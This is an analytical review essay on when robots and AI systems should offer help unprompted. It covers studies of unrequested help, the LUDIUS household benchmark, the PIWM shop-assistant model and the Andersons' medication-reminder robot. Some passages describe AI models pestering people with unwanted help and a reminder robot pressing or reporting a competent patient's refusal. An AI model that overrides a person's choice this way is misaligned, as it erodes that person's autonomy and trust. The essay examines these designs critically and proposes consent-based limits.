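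ChristianaCare eventually changed the robots' job more than the nurses' work. It tried having the robots deliver pain-relief pumps automatically when a doctor ordered one. The system worked, but nurses thought waiting for a delivery was too risky and preferred to fetch the pumps themselves. When the grant ended, the hospital kept two robots, mainly to carry supplies from the equipment room and medicines for patients going home. Nurses were no longer the robots' priority users.

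## Robots that offer help nobody asked for

Nurses avoided ChristianaCare's robots when a delivery might come too late, but people also turn down help that would work well. *Should I Help?* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) draws on psychological research to list four drawbacks of being helped. Other people may think less of someone who needs help. The person helped may feel less capable, or that the result is no longer their own work. They may worry about the helper's effort and the favour they will owe. And when someone is learning a skill or recovering from an injury, help takes away practice.

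Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that two of these drawbacks may be smaller with a robot, because people worry less about a robot's opinion of them and may not feel they owe it anything. A robot can still make someone feel incompetent or take away a chance to practice, just as a person can.

### Feeling less competent

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether help feels worse when nobody asked for it. They had 761 working adults in the United States imagine preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and either the participant asked for help or the helper offered it first. Participants then rated how willing they would be to accept the help and how much it threatened their view of themselves, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

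| Helper | Who started it | Threat (mean) | Willingness to accept (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Participant | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Helper | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Participant | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Helper | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from either helper, by about 0.8 standard deviations for the colleague but only about 0.25 for ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT was more threatening than the colleague when people had asked for help, but slightly less threatening when they hadn't. Harari and Amir's conclusion that AI help is more threatening than human help therefore fits these averages only for requested help.

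The researchers think people feel comfortable asking a colleague for help because colleagues return favours, and that this norm doesn't extend to AI. If they're right, being able to repay a favour makes help easier to accept, even though owing one is a burden, and people can't repay a robot. The experiment didn't measure feelings of obligation, so this explanation remains a guess.

In a second experiment with 571 people, an AI add-on for PowerPoint either offered to draft some ideas or announced that it had already done so. Both were more threatening than help the participant had requested, and the two did not differ significantly. In LookOut's calculation, an unwanted question did less harm than an unwanted action. Asking first is probably less disruptive, but it may still suggest to people that they need help.

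Participants only imagined these situations, and the helper was software on a screen rather than a robot in the room. Harari and Amir also argue that people were less willing to accept help because they felt threatened. But the study measured threat and willingness in the same questionnaire, so people who disliked the helper for some other reason might have rated it badly on everything.

Harari and Amir cite earlier research in which people found unrequested help most threatening when the task was part of how they saw themselves. A keen cook might therefore be happy for a robot to carry the shopping but resent its advice about a sauce.

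### Weighing skill against cost

Ramnauth and colleagues define help as "an optional contribution that makes a specific, solvable task easier". Under their rule, a robot should offer help when it would benefit the person more than it would burden them. They leave out the robot's own effort because people expect robots to be available.

Utility has two parts. Task-related utility depends on how skilled the person and the robot are. Social utility is the company or security the person gets from being helped, and it can be negative for someone who dislikes robots. The overall cost combines the four above, and the researchers treat it as largely independent of skill.

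For a task that the two can share, they measure skill by speed. If *s<sub>h</sub>* is the human's skill and *s<sub>r</sub>* the robot's, the task-related utility is proportional to the time the person saves:

$$U = \frac{1}{s_h} - \frac{1}{s_h + s_r}$$

Suppose a person folds two loads of laundry an hour and a robot folds one. A load takes the person 30 minutes alone and 20 with the robot, so help saves 10 minutes. If being helped bothers the person as much as losing 12 minutes would, the robot should not offer. Someone who folds one load an hour would save 30 minutes, so if help bothers them equally, the robot should offer. At this level of bother, the robot should offer only to people who fold fewer than about 1.8 loads an hour.

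Deadlines change the result. The researchers set the utility to zero if the two would miss the deadline even together, and add a bonus *c* if the person would miss it alone but make it with help. Their printed formula has the inequalities the wrong way round, so the bonus could never apply. Following their explanation instead, with *T* as the time left, gives

$$U_T = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 1/(s_h+s_r) > T \\ U + c & \text{if } 1/(s_h+s_r) \le T < 1/s_h \\ U & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

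With a bonus worth 15 minutes and a cost of 12, the laundry cases come out as follows:

| Person | Time left | Alone | With the robot | Utility | Offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two loads an hour | No deadline | 30 min | 20 min | 10 | No |
| One load an hour | No deadline | 60 min | 30 min | 30 | Yes |
| Two loads an hour | 25 min | 30 min | 20 min | 25 | Yes |
| Two loads an hour | 15 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0 | No |

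The last row seems too strict for laundry, since half a folded load is better than none, but it would suit a task such as catching a train.

For some tasks, either the person or the robot must do the whole job. If utility is the time the person saves, it is proportional to 1/*s<sub>h</sub>*, where *s<sub>h</sub>* is the person's success rate, and doesn't depend on the robot's skill. A robot that took all afternoon to iron a shirt would be as useful as one that took five minutes. The researchers' alternative is to measure utility as the robot's success rate minus the person's, *s<sub>r</sub>* − *s<sub>h</sub>*. If the person irons 95% of shirts without scorching them and the robot 80%, the utility is −0.15 and the robot should leave the ironing to the person.

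### Problems with the rule

The rule does not distinguish offering help from giving it. Someone who declines an offer saves no time but may still feel judged. Suppose a declined offer is as bad for the slower folder as losing 4 minutes, while an accepted offer gains the equivalent of 30 − 12 = 18 minutes. By the same reasoning as Horvitz's threshold, the robot should offer only if the probability of acceptance is above 4 / (4 + 18), or about 18%.

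The assumption that cost doesn't depend on skill is also doubtful. People who are still bad at a task often benefit most from practice, yet the formula gives the highest utility to helping them. A robot that used saved time to decide when to help stroke patients dress would be most likely to help those with the most to relearn, unless its designer set a much higher cost for them. Ramnauth and colleagues say that robots should be cautious in rehabilitation, but they don't explain how to quantify lost practice.

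The researchers illustrate the framework with three imagined cases but did not test it with users. The cases involve a traveller who looks lost in a subway station, a home cook preparing a complex dinner, and a man in an eldercare facility whom the robot has known for months. In the cooking case, a robot with advanced skills offers discreet advice, while a less skilled one sets timers and prepares ingredients. The traveller smiles in relief when the robot approaches, but this reaction is also imagined. The cases show how a designer might apply the rule, but they are not evidence that people would welcome the resulting offers.

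The paper also leaves uncertainty about people's skills to future work. Calculating expected utility could address some of it. If a robot thinks a stranger is equally likely to be the fast folder or the slow one, help is worth 20 minutes on average. That is more than the 12 minutes counted against helping, so the robot should offer.

### Forecasting the result of doing nothing

In the laundry example, holding back means the person carries on alone. A shop assistant has to consider the effect of silence more carefully, because a customer left alone might find the right product or give up. *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents PIWM (Proactive Intent World Model), a system built for this decision. It has five options: greet the customer, ask what they need, give information, recommend a product, or hold, which means doing nothing for now.

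PIWM first turns a few video frames into a description of what the customer is visibly doing and a guess about what they want. It then forecasts what would follow from each option, including the customer's next state and the likely benefit and risk. Finally, it compares the forecasts and picks an option.

In one example, a customer stands near a display terminal, leans forward and looks from one part of the screen to another. Recommending something now might pressure them too early. Waiting would let them keep exploring but leave them unsure. The dataset's label for the best choice is to ask what they need.

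Zhang and colleagues tested how much the forecasts matter by removing some of them and running the system on 509 examples, most or all of them synthetic. When they removed the forecast for holding, the system could still choose to hold, and its instructions still explicitly allowed it.

| Forecasts available for the final choice | Correct choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five options | 324 | 63.7% |
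| All except hold | 244 | 47.9% |
| None | 231 | 45.4% |

Removing the forecast for "do nothing" eliminated 80 of the 93 correct choices that the full set of forecasts had added. Listing "do nothing" as an option therefore isn't enough without a description of what it would lead to, like the ones PIWM had for the other four options.

The drop in accuracy may also have occurred because the system received an unfamiliar input, a marker for "no prediction available", in place of the missing forecast. Removing the forecast for greeting instead would help test this explanation, because a similar drop would suggest that any missing forecast lowers accuracy. The researchers didn't run that comparison. The overall accuracy also doesn't show whether PIWM began to bother customers more or started holding back too often.

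PIWM is built on a small model. Two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher on the same test, at 69.0% and 69.7%. On scenes staged in real stores, PIWM chose the same action as sales experts in 63.2% of 418 cases. The general-purpose models scored below 27% on these scenes, but they were tested on only 237 of the cases, so the comparison is rough.

### When a household robot should step in

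*LUDIUS* tests more recent models in simulated homes. It has 750 scored episodes, and one of the 15 skills it covers is proactive intervention, which means deciding whether to step in without being asked. These episodes come in three kinds:

| Situation | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs it | Two residents pause for three seconds while talking | Stay out |
| Someone is about to make a mistake or break a safety, ethics or privacy norm | A resident heads out for groceries without knowing that it is raining hard | Step in |
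| Something unexpected happens | Glass breaks in the kitchen and a person nearby recoils | Check on the person and warn them |

In the second kind, a warning is not enough if the robot could have prevented the harm and lets it continue.

In one episode, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue towel, which his wife Margaret keeps for guests. To pass, the robot must tell him this without being asked. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did, while GPT-5.6 Sol only answered, "All right, Arthur."

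Across the three general household editions, the best models from six developers passed an average of about 72% of episodes for proactive intervention and joint action (working with someone towards a shared goal). Neither skill was among the three weakest, so the average for proactive intervention alone must be between about 68% and 76%. The models did much better at changing course after a correction, passing 88% to 89% of episodes.

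Six leading models made both kinds of error. In about 40% of their failures in this category, they offered unwanted help or joined a conversation that didn't include them. For example, most of the models brought a resident called Emily her cup while she was reading. In the other failures, they didn't do something they should have done. When the doorbell rang, all six went to the door, but they were expected to turn off Arthur's television so that he could answer it. Some households would surely prefer the robot to get the door. The researchers designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, and they acknowledge that this simplifies situations where several outcomes are appropriate.

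The simulation also makes timing easier than it would be in a home. The clock stops while a model thinks, so taking ten seconds to decide whether to join a conversation doesn't make the robot late. Each episode also starts from a history in which the robot behaved correctly, whatever the model did earlier, so if the robot pestered Emily on Monday, she is no more irritated with it on Tuesday.

### What counts as success

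A woman recovering from a stroke might take 20 minutes to button a cardigan that a robot could button in one. If success means a finished task, the robot should button it. Ramnauth and colleagues' rule subtracts the harm to her pride and the practice she would lose, so a robot following it may leave her alone, but only if somebody has estimated those losses well.

PIWM and LUDIUS instead count a choice as correct when it matches an answer fixed in advance. That answer can be to do nothing, which improves on rewarding only finished tasks, but the result also depends on whose judgment the answer represents. PIWM's labels come from rules and experts in sales, and its forecasts follow customers through stages towards a purchase. Zhang and colleagues warn that appearing more likely to buy is no substitute for the customer's welfare, and that they have not shown any benefit to customers. LUDIUS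 has no such commercial goal, but most of its episodes last two to four simulated minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

None of the three measured whether real people accept the offers. Harari and Amir asked about acceptance, but only in imagined situations. Acceptance would help show whether offers are welcome, but it would not be enough to show whether they are good for the woman with the cardigan. She might say yes every morning because she is tired or wants to be polite, and gradually lose the ability to dress herself. If she says no, the offer may still have been useful because it let her know that help is available. Whether a robot should ever override a refusal is a separate question, and a more serious one when the help is medication.

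Neef and Bruno propose a robot for older people living at home that would keep assessing what a person can do and adjust its help to preserve those abilities. They point out that robots giving physical assistance typically do either the whole task or none of it. A robot could instead hold the cardigan steady while the woman did the buttons herself. This is a design concept with no results so far. A trial would have to last for months and include mornings without the robot, to see whether she could still manage the buttons and whether she wanted the robot back.

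## A medication reminder robot: when to remind, accept a refusal or alert a clinician

When someone refuses their medicine, a reminder robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal, remind them again later, or tell a clinician. A woman who refuses a heart drug may end up in hospital, whereas refusing help with her cardigan only means she takes longer to dress.

In the 2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson designed a system to make this decision. They called it EthEl, for "ethical eldercare robot", and later ran its principle on Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes Nao as the first robot, to the Andersons' knowledge, to choose its actions using an ethical principle. Nao could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, typically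 a doctor. The technology is old, but the Andersons wrote down exactly when a machine may alert the overseer if a patient refuses medicine, so anyone can check the rule and dispute it.

### What the robot compares

For each drug, the overseer enters when the dose is due, the maximum harm from missing it, how long that harm would take to develop, the maximum benefit from taking it, and how long that benefit would take to disappear. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, give "none", "some" and "considerable" as possible entries for harm. The robot uses these inputs to calculate how much each option satisfies or violates the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. These levels change over time, so staying quiet can become the wrong choice within a couple of hours.

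The philosopher W. D. Ross called duties like these prima facie duties, meaning each is binding unless another overrides it. For example, people should keep their promises, but they should break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross's theory has no rule for deciding which duty takes priority, and Susan Anderson told UConn Today that this is why few people adopted it. The Andersons wanted to work out such a rule from particular cases.

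In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson score each option on each duty, with positive numbers for satisfying the duty and negative numbers for violating it. In one example, a patient refuses a drug that prevents harm. Notifying the overseer scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. Notifying is therefore 2 points better on preventing harm and 2 points worse on respecting autonomy. The robot then needs a rule for deciding whether the advantage in preventing harm is large enough to justify notifying.

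### Learning the rule from agreed cases

The Andersons' program GenEth derives such a rule from cases that an ethicist has already decided. Their paper, *GENETH*, applies the program to four cases about medication. The last three columns of the table show how much better notifying satisfies each duty than not notifying does.

| What the dose would do | Patient's response | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
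|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Refuses | Notify | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Give a small benefit | Refuses | Do not notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Give a considerable benefit | Refuses | Notify | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Give a small benefit | Does not respond | Notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |

GenEth starts with a rule that treats every action as equally good. It then raises the minimum lead that one action must have over another on each duty, one step at a time, until the rule gives no wrong answers. If this rules out a right answer, GenEth adds another clause to cover it.

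When two cases have the same numbers but opposite answers, GenEth prompts the ethicist to change one of the answers or find a difference between the cases. Small and considerable benefits originally had the same score, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit. The patient who does not respond had the same numbers as the one who refuses a small benefit, so the ethicist added a fourth duty, to maintain interaction with the patient.

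After the first three cases, the rule is that notifying is preferable if

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \ge 3 \quad\text{or}\quad (\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1 \ \text{and}\ \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \ge -3 \ \text{and}\ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1)$$

where each Δ is the lead of notifying over not notifying. When a patient refuses, notifying is 2 behind on autonomy, so the third clause fails and the robot notifies only if the lead on harm or benefit is large enough. The third clause matters when the robot runs the comparison the other way round. It is what makes not notifying preferable when the patient refuses a small benefit.

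### Two refusals, hour by hour

Suppose two residents of a care home are due a dose at 8:00, and both say "no, thank you". One is refusing a critical heart drug, and the other a painkiller for a mildly sore knee. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Missing the heart drug does a harm of 1, which builds up steadily over three hours. The painkiller offers a benefit of 1, which the resident loses steadily over four hours. The robot checks once an hour and may repeat its reminder once. Because a reminder intrudes less than a report, it needs only half the lead a report does, which is 0.5 on harm or 1.5 on benefit.

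| Time | Heart drug: lead on harm | Robot's action | Painkiller: lead on benefit | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 | Reminds, accepts the refusal for now | 0 | Reminds, accepts the refusal for now |
| 9:00 | 0.67 | Reminds again | 0.5 | Waits |
| 10:00 | 1.33 | Tells the nurse | 1.0 | Waits |
| 11:00 | | | 1.5 | Reminds again |
| 12:00 | | | 2.0 | Drops the matter |

Both residents said the same words, and reporting their refusals would violate their autonomy equally. The robot reports only the first resident's refusal because the lead on harm passes 1. For the second resident, the lead on benefit can never rise above 2, and the robot needs a lead of 3 to report. AZoRobotics described the same idea in its coverage of Nao, saying the robot might insist or report the refusal to a human if someone could not survive without a drug.

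The result depends heavily on what the clinician enters. If the painkiller relieved debilitating pain, its benefit would be 2 instead of 1, and the robot would tell the nurse at 11:00. If the clinician entered the sore knee as a harm of 1 instead of a lost benefit of 1, the robot would tell the nurse at 10:00. The Andersons themselves have counted pain both as a lost benefit and as a harm. In their 2015 scenario, EthEl reminds a man to take a drug meant to make him more comfortable and accepts his postponement because only a small benefit is at stake. Later, when he is close to being in a lot of pain, the robot counts another delay as a failure to prevent harm, and when he ignores the robot, it tells a nurse.

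### When reminding becomes pressure

The first reminder is informative because the person may have forgotten the dose. After a clear refusal, another reminder gives them new information only if circumstances have changed, such as when the pain will soon get worse, or if they have trouble remembering earlier conversations. Otherwise, repeating the reminder mainly makes refusing more tiresome. This is a mild form of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good.

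The Andersons recognise that reminding people too often violates their autonomy, but the robot can account for this only if its scores do. A later version for Nao has seven duties and six actions, including a warning between reminding and notifying. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives an example in which a reminder at the scheduled time scores 0 for autonomy, a warning −1 and notifying −2. A score of 0 seems right for the first reminder but not for the fifth on the same morning. A designer could lower the autonomy score with each repeat, so that the robot would remind someone again only if more was at stake in missing the drug.

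In that example, the robot also gets credit for keeping a commitment when it reminds the patient on time. If the patient asked for reminders, that commitment justifies reminding her better than the drug's benefit does, since the robot is doing what she wanted. It also suggests a limit, because if she asked for one reminder at eight, the robot has kept its commitment once it has given that reminder.

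Some people refuse medication only because the robot reminds them at a bad time. The man in the 2015 scenario was in the middle of a conversation when the robot first arrived, and he was still preoccupied when it came back. None of the duties in the medication cases covers interrupting people at a bad time. A robot that judged interruptibility, like the one Banerjee and colleagues tested, might have waited for a pause in the conversation, and the man might then have agreed. Without that ability, EthEl may cause a refusal by interrupting at a bad time and then report the patient for refusing.

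The full rule treats silence more strictly than refusal. The robot reports a resident who ignores it, but not one who says no to a mild painkiller. The Andersons explain that the overseer needs to know when a patient isn't responding, which makes sense if the patient might be unconscious. It makes less sense if she is watching television and tired of the robot. If the robot can see that she is awake and moving, it has little reason to treat her silence as an emergency.

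### Does reporting a refusal break trust?

The clause about harm doesn't mention autonomy, so once the lead on harm reaches 1, the robot reports a refusal whatever the patient's reason. Under the Andersons' earlier principle for human health workers, they should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous, for example because of pain or irrational fear. The robot's principle drops that condition, although the Andersons assume its patients are competent adults. The robot would therefore still report a woman who had thought carefully about a drug's side effects and decided to stop taking it.

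One argument for having the robot report a refusal is that the decision then passes to a person, who can talk to the patient and may well respect her choice. The report itself doesn't force her to take the pill. A nurse who brought the same pill would presumably also record that she had refused it.

Patients know that a nurse works for the clinic, but they may think of a robot in their living room as their own. In *The Ethics of Smart Pills and Self-Acting Devices*, Klugman, Dunn and colleagues (2018) argue that combining a drug with monitoring technology changes the patient's relationship with a clinician, who can now verify what the patient would otherwise be trusted to do. They also raise the problem of third parties monitoring treatment directly. A patient who learns that her robot reports refusals might start accepting pills and throwing them away, and then the clinician would know less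 than before.

Who receives the report matters too. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, asked more than 320 people whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, and their answers depended on who owned the robot. People might make a similar distinction about medicine. Patients probably expect a hospital's robot to tell a nurse about a missed dose. If a patient bought the robot herself, having it tell her daughter is much harder to defend unless the patient agreed to it.

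### What consent in advance can justify

The simplest way to make reporting fair is to agree on the rules with the patient beforehand. A man with a heart condition might agree that the robot will remind him twice, then tell his nurse if he still refuses, and never tell his family. He would know what the robot will do if he refuses a dose, and he could choose different rules for his painkillers.

A patient consents to a robot reporting on him only if he understands the terms. Klugman and colleagues point out that patients who use digital medicine face both an informed consent process and a user agreement, which raises questions about how much they understand. A patient who taps "accept" during setup has not necessarily agreed to the reporting.

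A harder problem arises if the patient agrees in January that the robot may report refused doses, then says in March, "Don't tell anyone about this one." Always obeying his latest instruction would defeat the agreement in the situation he made it for, but always following the agreement would prevent a competent adult from changing his mind. One compromise is to let him cancel the agreement at any time, but have the cancellation take effect only after he has spoken to the nurse. This seems acceptable for reporting because he can still refuse the drug. The same agreement could not justify hiding the drug in his food after he had refused it, because that would take away his freedom to refuse.

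Advance consent matters most for people whose judgment is declining, and the Andersons exclude them by assuming that patients are competent. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, and they are among the people reminder robots are meant to help. Many can still make decisions about their treatment, so a diagnosis alone shouldn't cancel their right to refuse.

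In medical ethics, people who decide for a patient who can no longer do so should first follow reliable information about her own beliefs, values and preferences. They should turn to her best interests only when that information is missing, according to a teaching guide from Baylor College of Medicine (2026). A robot should therefore give a woman's recorded wish to avoid a sedating drug more weight than a clinician's estimate of the drug's benefit. But a person still needs to judge whether she has lost the capacity to decide, since a wrong judgment would take away rights she still has.

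### Is experts' agreement enough?

Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the rules in *GenEth* by asking five ethicists 28 questions each about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so they test whether other ethicists accept the original answers, but not whether the rules extend to new cases.

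The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons reply that this is a sensitive area where a machine is less likely to work, but a robot that repeats a reminder after a refusal does something very similar. Because the test used written questions, it doesn't show whether patients take more of their medicine or feel less harassed.

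The Andersons also reply more generally that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This is a sensible limit, but it may exclude more than they intend. In the heart drug example, the ethicist's cases show that the robot should report when the lead on harm is 2 and should not when it is 0. Any minimum above 0 and up to 2 fits these cases, so the robot could report at almost any time between 8:00 and 11:00. GenEth sets the minimum at 1 because it raises it in whole steps. The timing of the report therefore depends largely on the search procedure, although the ethicist decided whether the robot should report at all.

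Adding cases with intermediate levels of harm to GenEth could narrow this range. But ethicists who agree about a dangerous omission and a harmless one may well disagree about the cases in between. If they do, the robot should not choose when to act, according to the Andersons' own limit. The patient and her doctor could agree on a time instead, without needing a consensus among ethicists.

Ethicists also don't live with the robot. Robohub describes a survey about Annie, an elderly woman who refuses her medication, and criticises discussions of robot behaviour for considering only academics, engineers and lawmakers. Asking users would show what they find acceptable, though the majority could still be wrong about how the robot should treat Annie. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues draw their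 cases from several frameworks because there is no agreement on a correct moral theory. This makes the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to decide which framework the robot follows when they conflict.

### Can a robot compare the duties?

The Andersons' rule subtracts scores only within a single duty, never adding harm to autonomy, and then checks each difference against that duty's own minimum. This partly answers a possible objection that health and autonomy have no common unit, so subtracting scores gives a false impression of precision. The Andersons also report having proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties relate.

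However, fixed weights would be enough for the three refusals in the table. With weights of 1.5 for harm, 1 for autonomy and 0.7 for benefit, the weighted sum of the leads gives the right answer each time. The separate clauses can also overlook the combined effect of two losses. Suppose missing a drug gives notifying a lead of 0.9 on harm and 2.9 on benefit. Each lead is just short of its minimum, so the robot stays quiet, even though the two losses together may be worse than a single loss it would report.

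Both methods involve weighing harm against the patient's privacy at some stage. If a rule reports every refusal above a certain level of harm, whoever set that level has already decided that this much harm outweighs privacy. The Andersons' method makes the decision traceable, because the robot can show which clause led it to notify and which cases the clause came from. A patient or doctor who objects can then see what to change.

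### The reason behind a refusal

A patient might refuse a pill because she has already taken it, it made her dizzy yesterday, or another doctor told her to stop. If she has already taken it, persuading her could lead to a double dose. The robot's duties don't cover these reasons, so it treats all these refusals alike.

Reporting a refusal to a nurse works well because the nurse can ask the patient why she refused. If the robot accepts the refusal instead, nobody finds out her reason, which may matter more than the dose. For example, she may have turned down a mild painkiller because she has started feeling sick and confused. A current language model could ask her why and pass on her answer, which Nao could not do nearly as well, but she should still be free not to answer.

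The robot's decision should also depend on how likely the harm is. The overseer enters the most harm that could occur, which for many drugs is serious but very unlikely. An expected-utility calculation would multiply the harm by its probability, but the Andersons leave probability to other parts of the system that supply the scores. If a cautious doctor entered the worst case for every drug, the robot would report almost every refusal. Nurses might then start to ignore the reports, including the one about the heart drug.

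The robot could save less urgent refusals for the patient's next appointment, along with any reasons she wants to share, rather than alerting a nurse immediately or staying quiet. This would avoid interrupting the nurse, and the doctor would still learn, for example, that the patient had refused a painkiller six times in two weeks. Because this is still a report, the patient should know about it and be able to turn it off.

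## Household robots: learning which chores suit the moment

The Andersons' reminder robot took its rule from cases that an ethicist had decided. No profession sets standards for when to vacuum, so a household robot has to get its norms elsewhere. Some researchers train robots on ordinary people's ratings of what a robot might do in a given scene, while others write the norms down as rules.

A hard case for both methods is when Ruth is asleep on the living-room sofa and Colin comes in and asks the robot to vacuum there.

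### Training on people's ratings

MANNERS-DB, the dataset behind *Mind Your Manners!*, consists of pictures of 750 scenes in a simulated living room. The scenes vary in the number of people, from none to nine, as well as in the children, pets, groupings, distances and music. About 15 English-speaking people rated each scene, scoring eight robot actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Being close to people lowered the ratings for vacuuming but raised them for starting a conversation, so here too the appropriateness of an action depended on the situation.

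The researchers then trained a Bayesian neural network to predict the scores. It doesn't look at the picture. Instead, it receives 29 numbers describing the scene, such as the distance to the nearest child and whether the robot is facing a group. An ordinary network has one value for each connection, but a Bayesian network has a range of plausible values, which stays wide where the training data settle little. This network also reports an uncertainty σ with each predicted score ŷ. When a person's actual rating is *y*, the main part of the training penalty is

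$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

If the prediction is 2 points off, the penalty is 2.0 when the network outputs a σ of 1, but only 1.2 when it outputs a σ of 2. If the prediction is half a point off, the penalties for the same two values of σ are 0.1 and 0.7. Training therefore favors high uncertainty only where the network's errors are large.

This could help a robot decide when to ask. If vacuuming has a predicted score of 3 and a small σ, most people probably find it neither good nor bad. If σ is large, some people may welcome it and others may object, so the robot has more reason to ask first.

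The network's root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, averaged 0.48 points across all actions. A version that learned the actions one at a time had an error of 0.63, partly because it had less training data for each. Networks that learn in sequence tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, this version's training changed a connection less when the estimate of its value was more certain. Once it had learned an action, its error on that action stayed low while it learned the rest.

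### Adding a language model and explanations

A language model can predict, to some extent, when vacuuming would be rude. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) starts from these predictions and corrects them using people's explanations. It uses MannersDB+, an extended dataset with 3,000 scenes, three kinds of robot and 9,238 sets of ratings.

GRACE first predicts whether people would agree about a scene. If it predicts agreement, it uses the language model's scores. Otherwise, a small network adjusts those scores using a person's explanation, which GRACE reduces to seven categories, such as whether people are busy, whether the robot is too close and whether the action is safe.

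| Method | Error (points) | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Network using scene features | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.52 |

GRACE was trained on human scores and GPT-4o alone was not, which accounts for some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of explanations, Doğan and colleagues also trained a network to correct GPT-4o's scores without using explanations. On the ratings that came with a usable explanation, this network's error was 1.21, compared with 1.09 for GRACE.

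However, the explanations came from the same people whose scores GRACE was predicting, and an explanation that calls an action dangerous almost reveals the score. A robot at home would have to ask for the explanation before acting, and it could instead ask whether to vacuum.

The step that predicts disagreement is only slightly better than guessing. The best classifier scored 56% on MannersDB+, where guessing would score 50%. Eleven people who tried the task scored 45%. Accuracy reached 64% on the original dataset, which has about 15 ratings per scene instead of three, so it better shows where people disagree. A robot with this classifier would often ask about scenes that most people agree on and fail to ask about divisive ones.

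### Moving from the living room to the office

A crowded living room may mean a party, where serving food is welcome, while a crowded office may mean a meeting. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, trained a network on 1,000 simulated home scenes and then on 200 scenes from each of five office settings: two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. People had rated nine actions in each scene, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

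EDD makes two copies of each picture. In one, boxes cover the people, and decoy boxes are added so that the covered areas don't reveal where people are. The other shows only the people. Separate branches of the network process the two copies, and a final stage combines the results. To limit forgetting, EDD keeps 60 old scenes and trains on them again while it learns a new room.

| Method | Error (points) | Correlation with average ratings |
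|---|---|---|
| EDD | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| DUCA, from computer vision | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| DARE++, from computer vision | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| FedLGR, an earlier method for robots | 2.09 | −0.05 |

EDD had the best results, but some of the competing models were weak. FedLGR did worse than always answering 3, which could never be off by more than 2 points. The vision-language models tested were also very small by current standards. Qwen had no training on the ratings, yet its error was close to EDD's, probably because most average ratings are near the middle of the scale, so a model can score well without distinguishing good moments from bad. The correlations are therefore more informative, and they clearly favour EDD.

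Rehearsal reduced forgetting. After EDD learned later rooms, its error on earlier rooms rose by an average of 0.02 points, compared with 0.08 without rehearsal. Splitting the picture, the paper's main idea, lowered the overall error only from 0.79 to 0.78, which is less than the variation between test runs. Training on all the rooms at once gave errors of 0.75 to 0.76, so learning them in sequence raised the error only slightly. The order of the rooms also had a modest effect. The error on home scenes was 0.84 when the home came last and 0.93 when the order alternated between very different rooms.

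These results show how well EDD retains what it learned in rooms where it has trained. They don't show how well that learning transfers to a new room, because Karpinski and colleagues did not report EDD's error in a room before it had trained there. That is the error that matters on a robot's first day in somebody's house.

### Writing norms as rules

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) instead gives explicit norms to Nao, the robot the Andersons used. It represents the robot's beliefs about the situation, its desires (the goals it could pursue) and its intentions (the plans it has chosen). It uses fuzzy logic to handle vague words, so a distance of 2 metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. A language model generates the conversation.

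When a stranger sits down in front of the robot, the camera detects a face and estimates its distance. Five times a second, one component collects such readings and interprets them using rules. A short distance suggests a personal situation, a medium distance a social one, and a long distance a public one. SONAR then forms the beliefs that a person is visible, is at a social distance and has not been greeted. Together, these beliefs trigger a norm that obliges the robot to greet the person. Greeting becomes a goal, and SONAR selects a plan to ask the person's name, store it and ask about their day. Another norm prohibits other topics until the greeting is done. A rule also sets the voice to medium volume because the situation is social.

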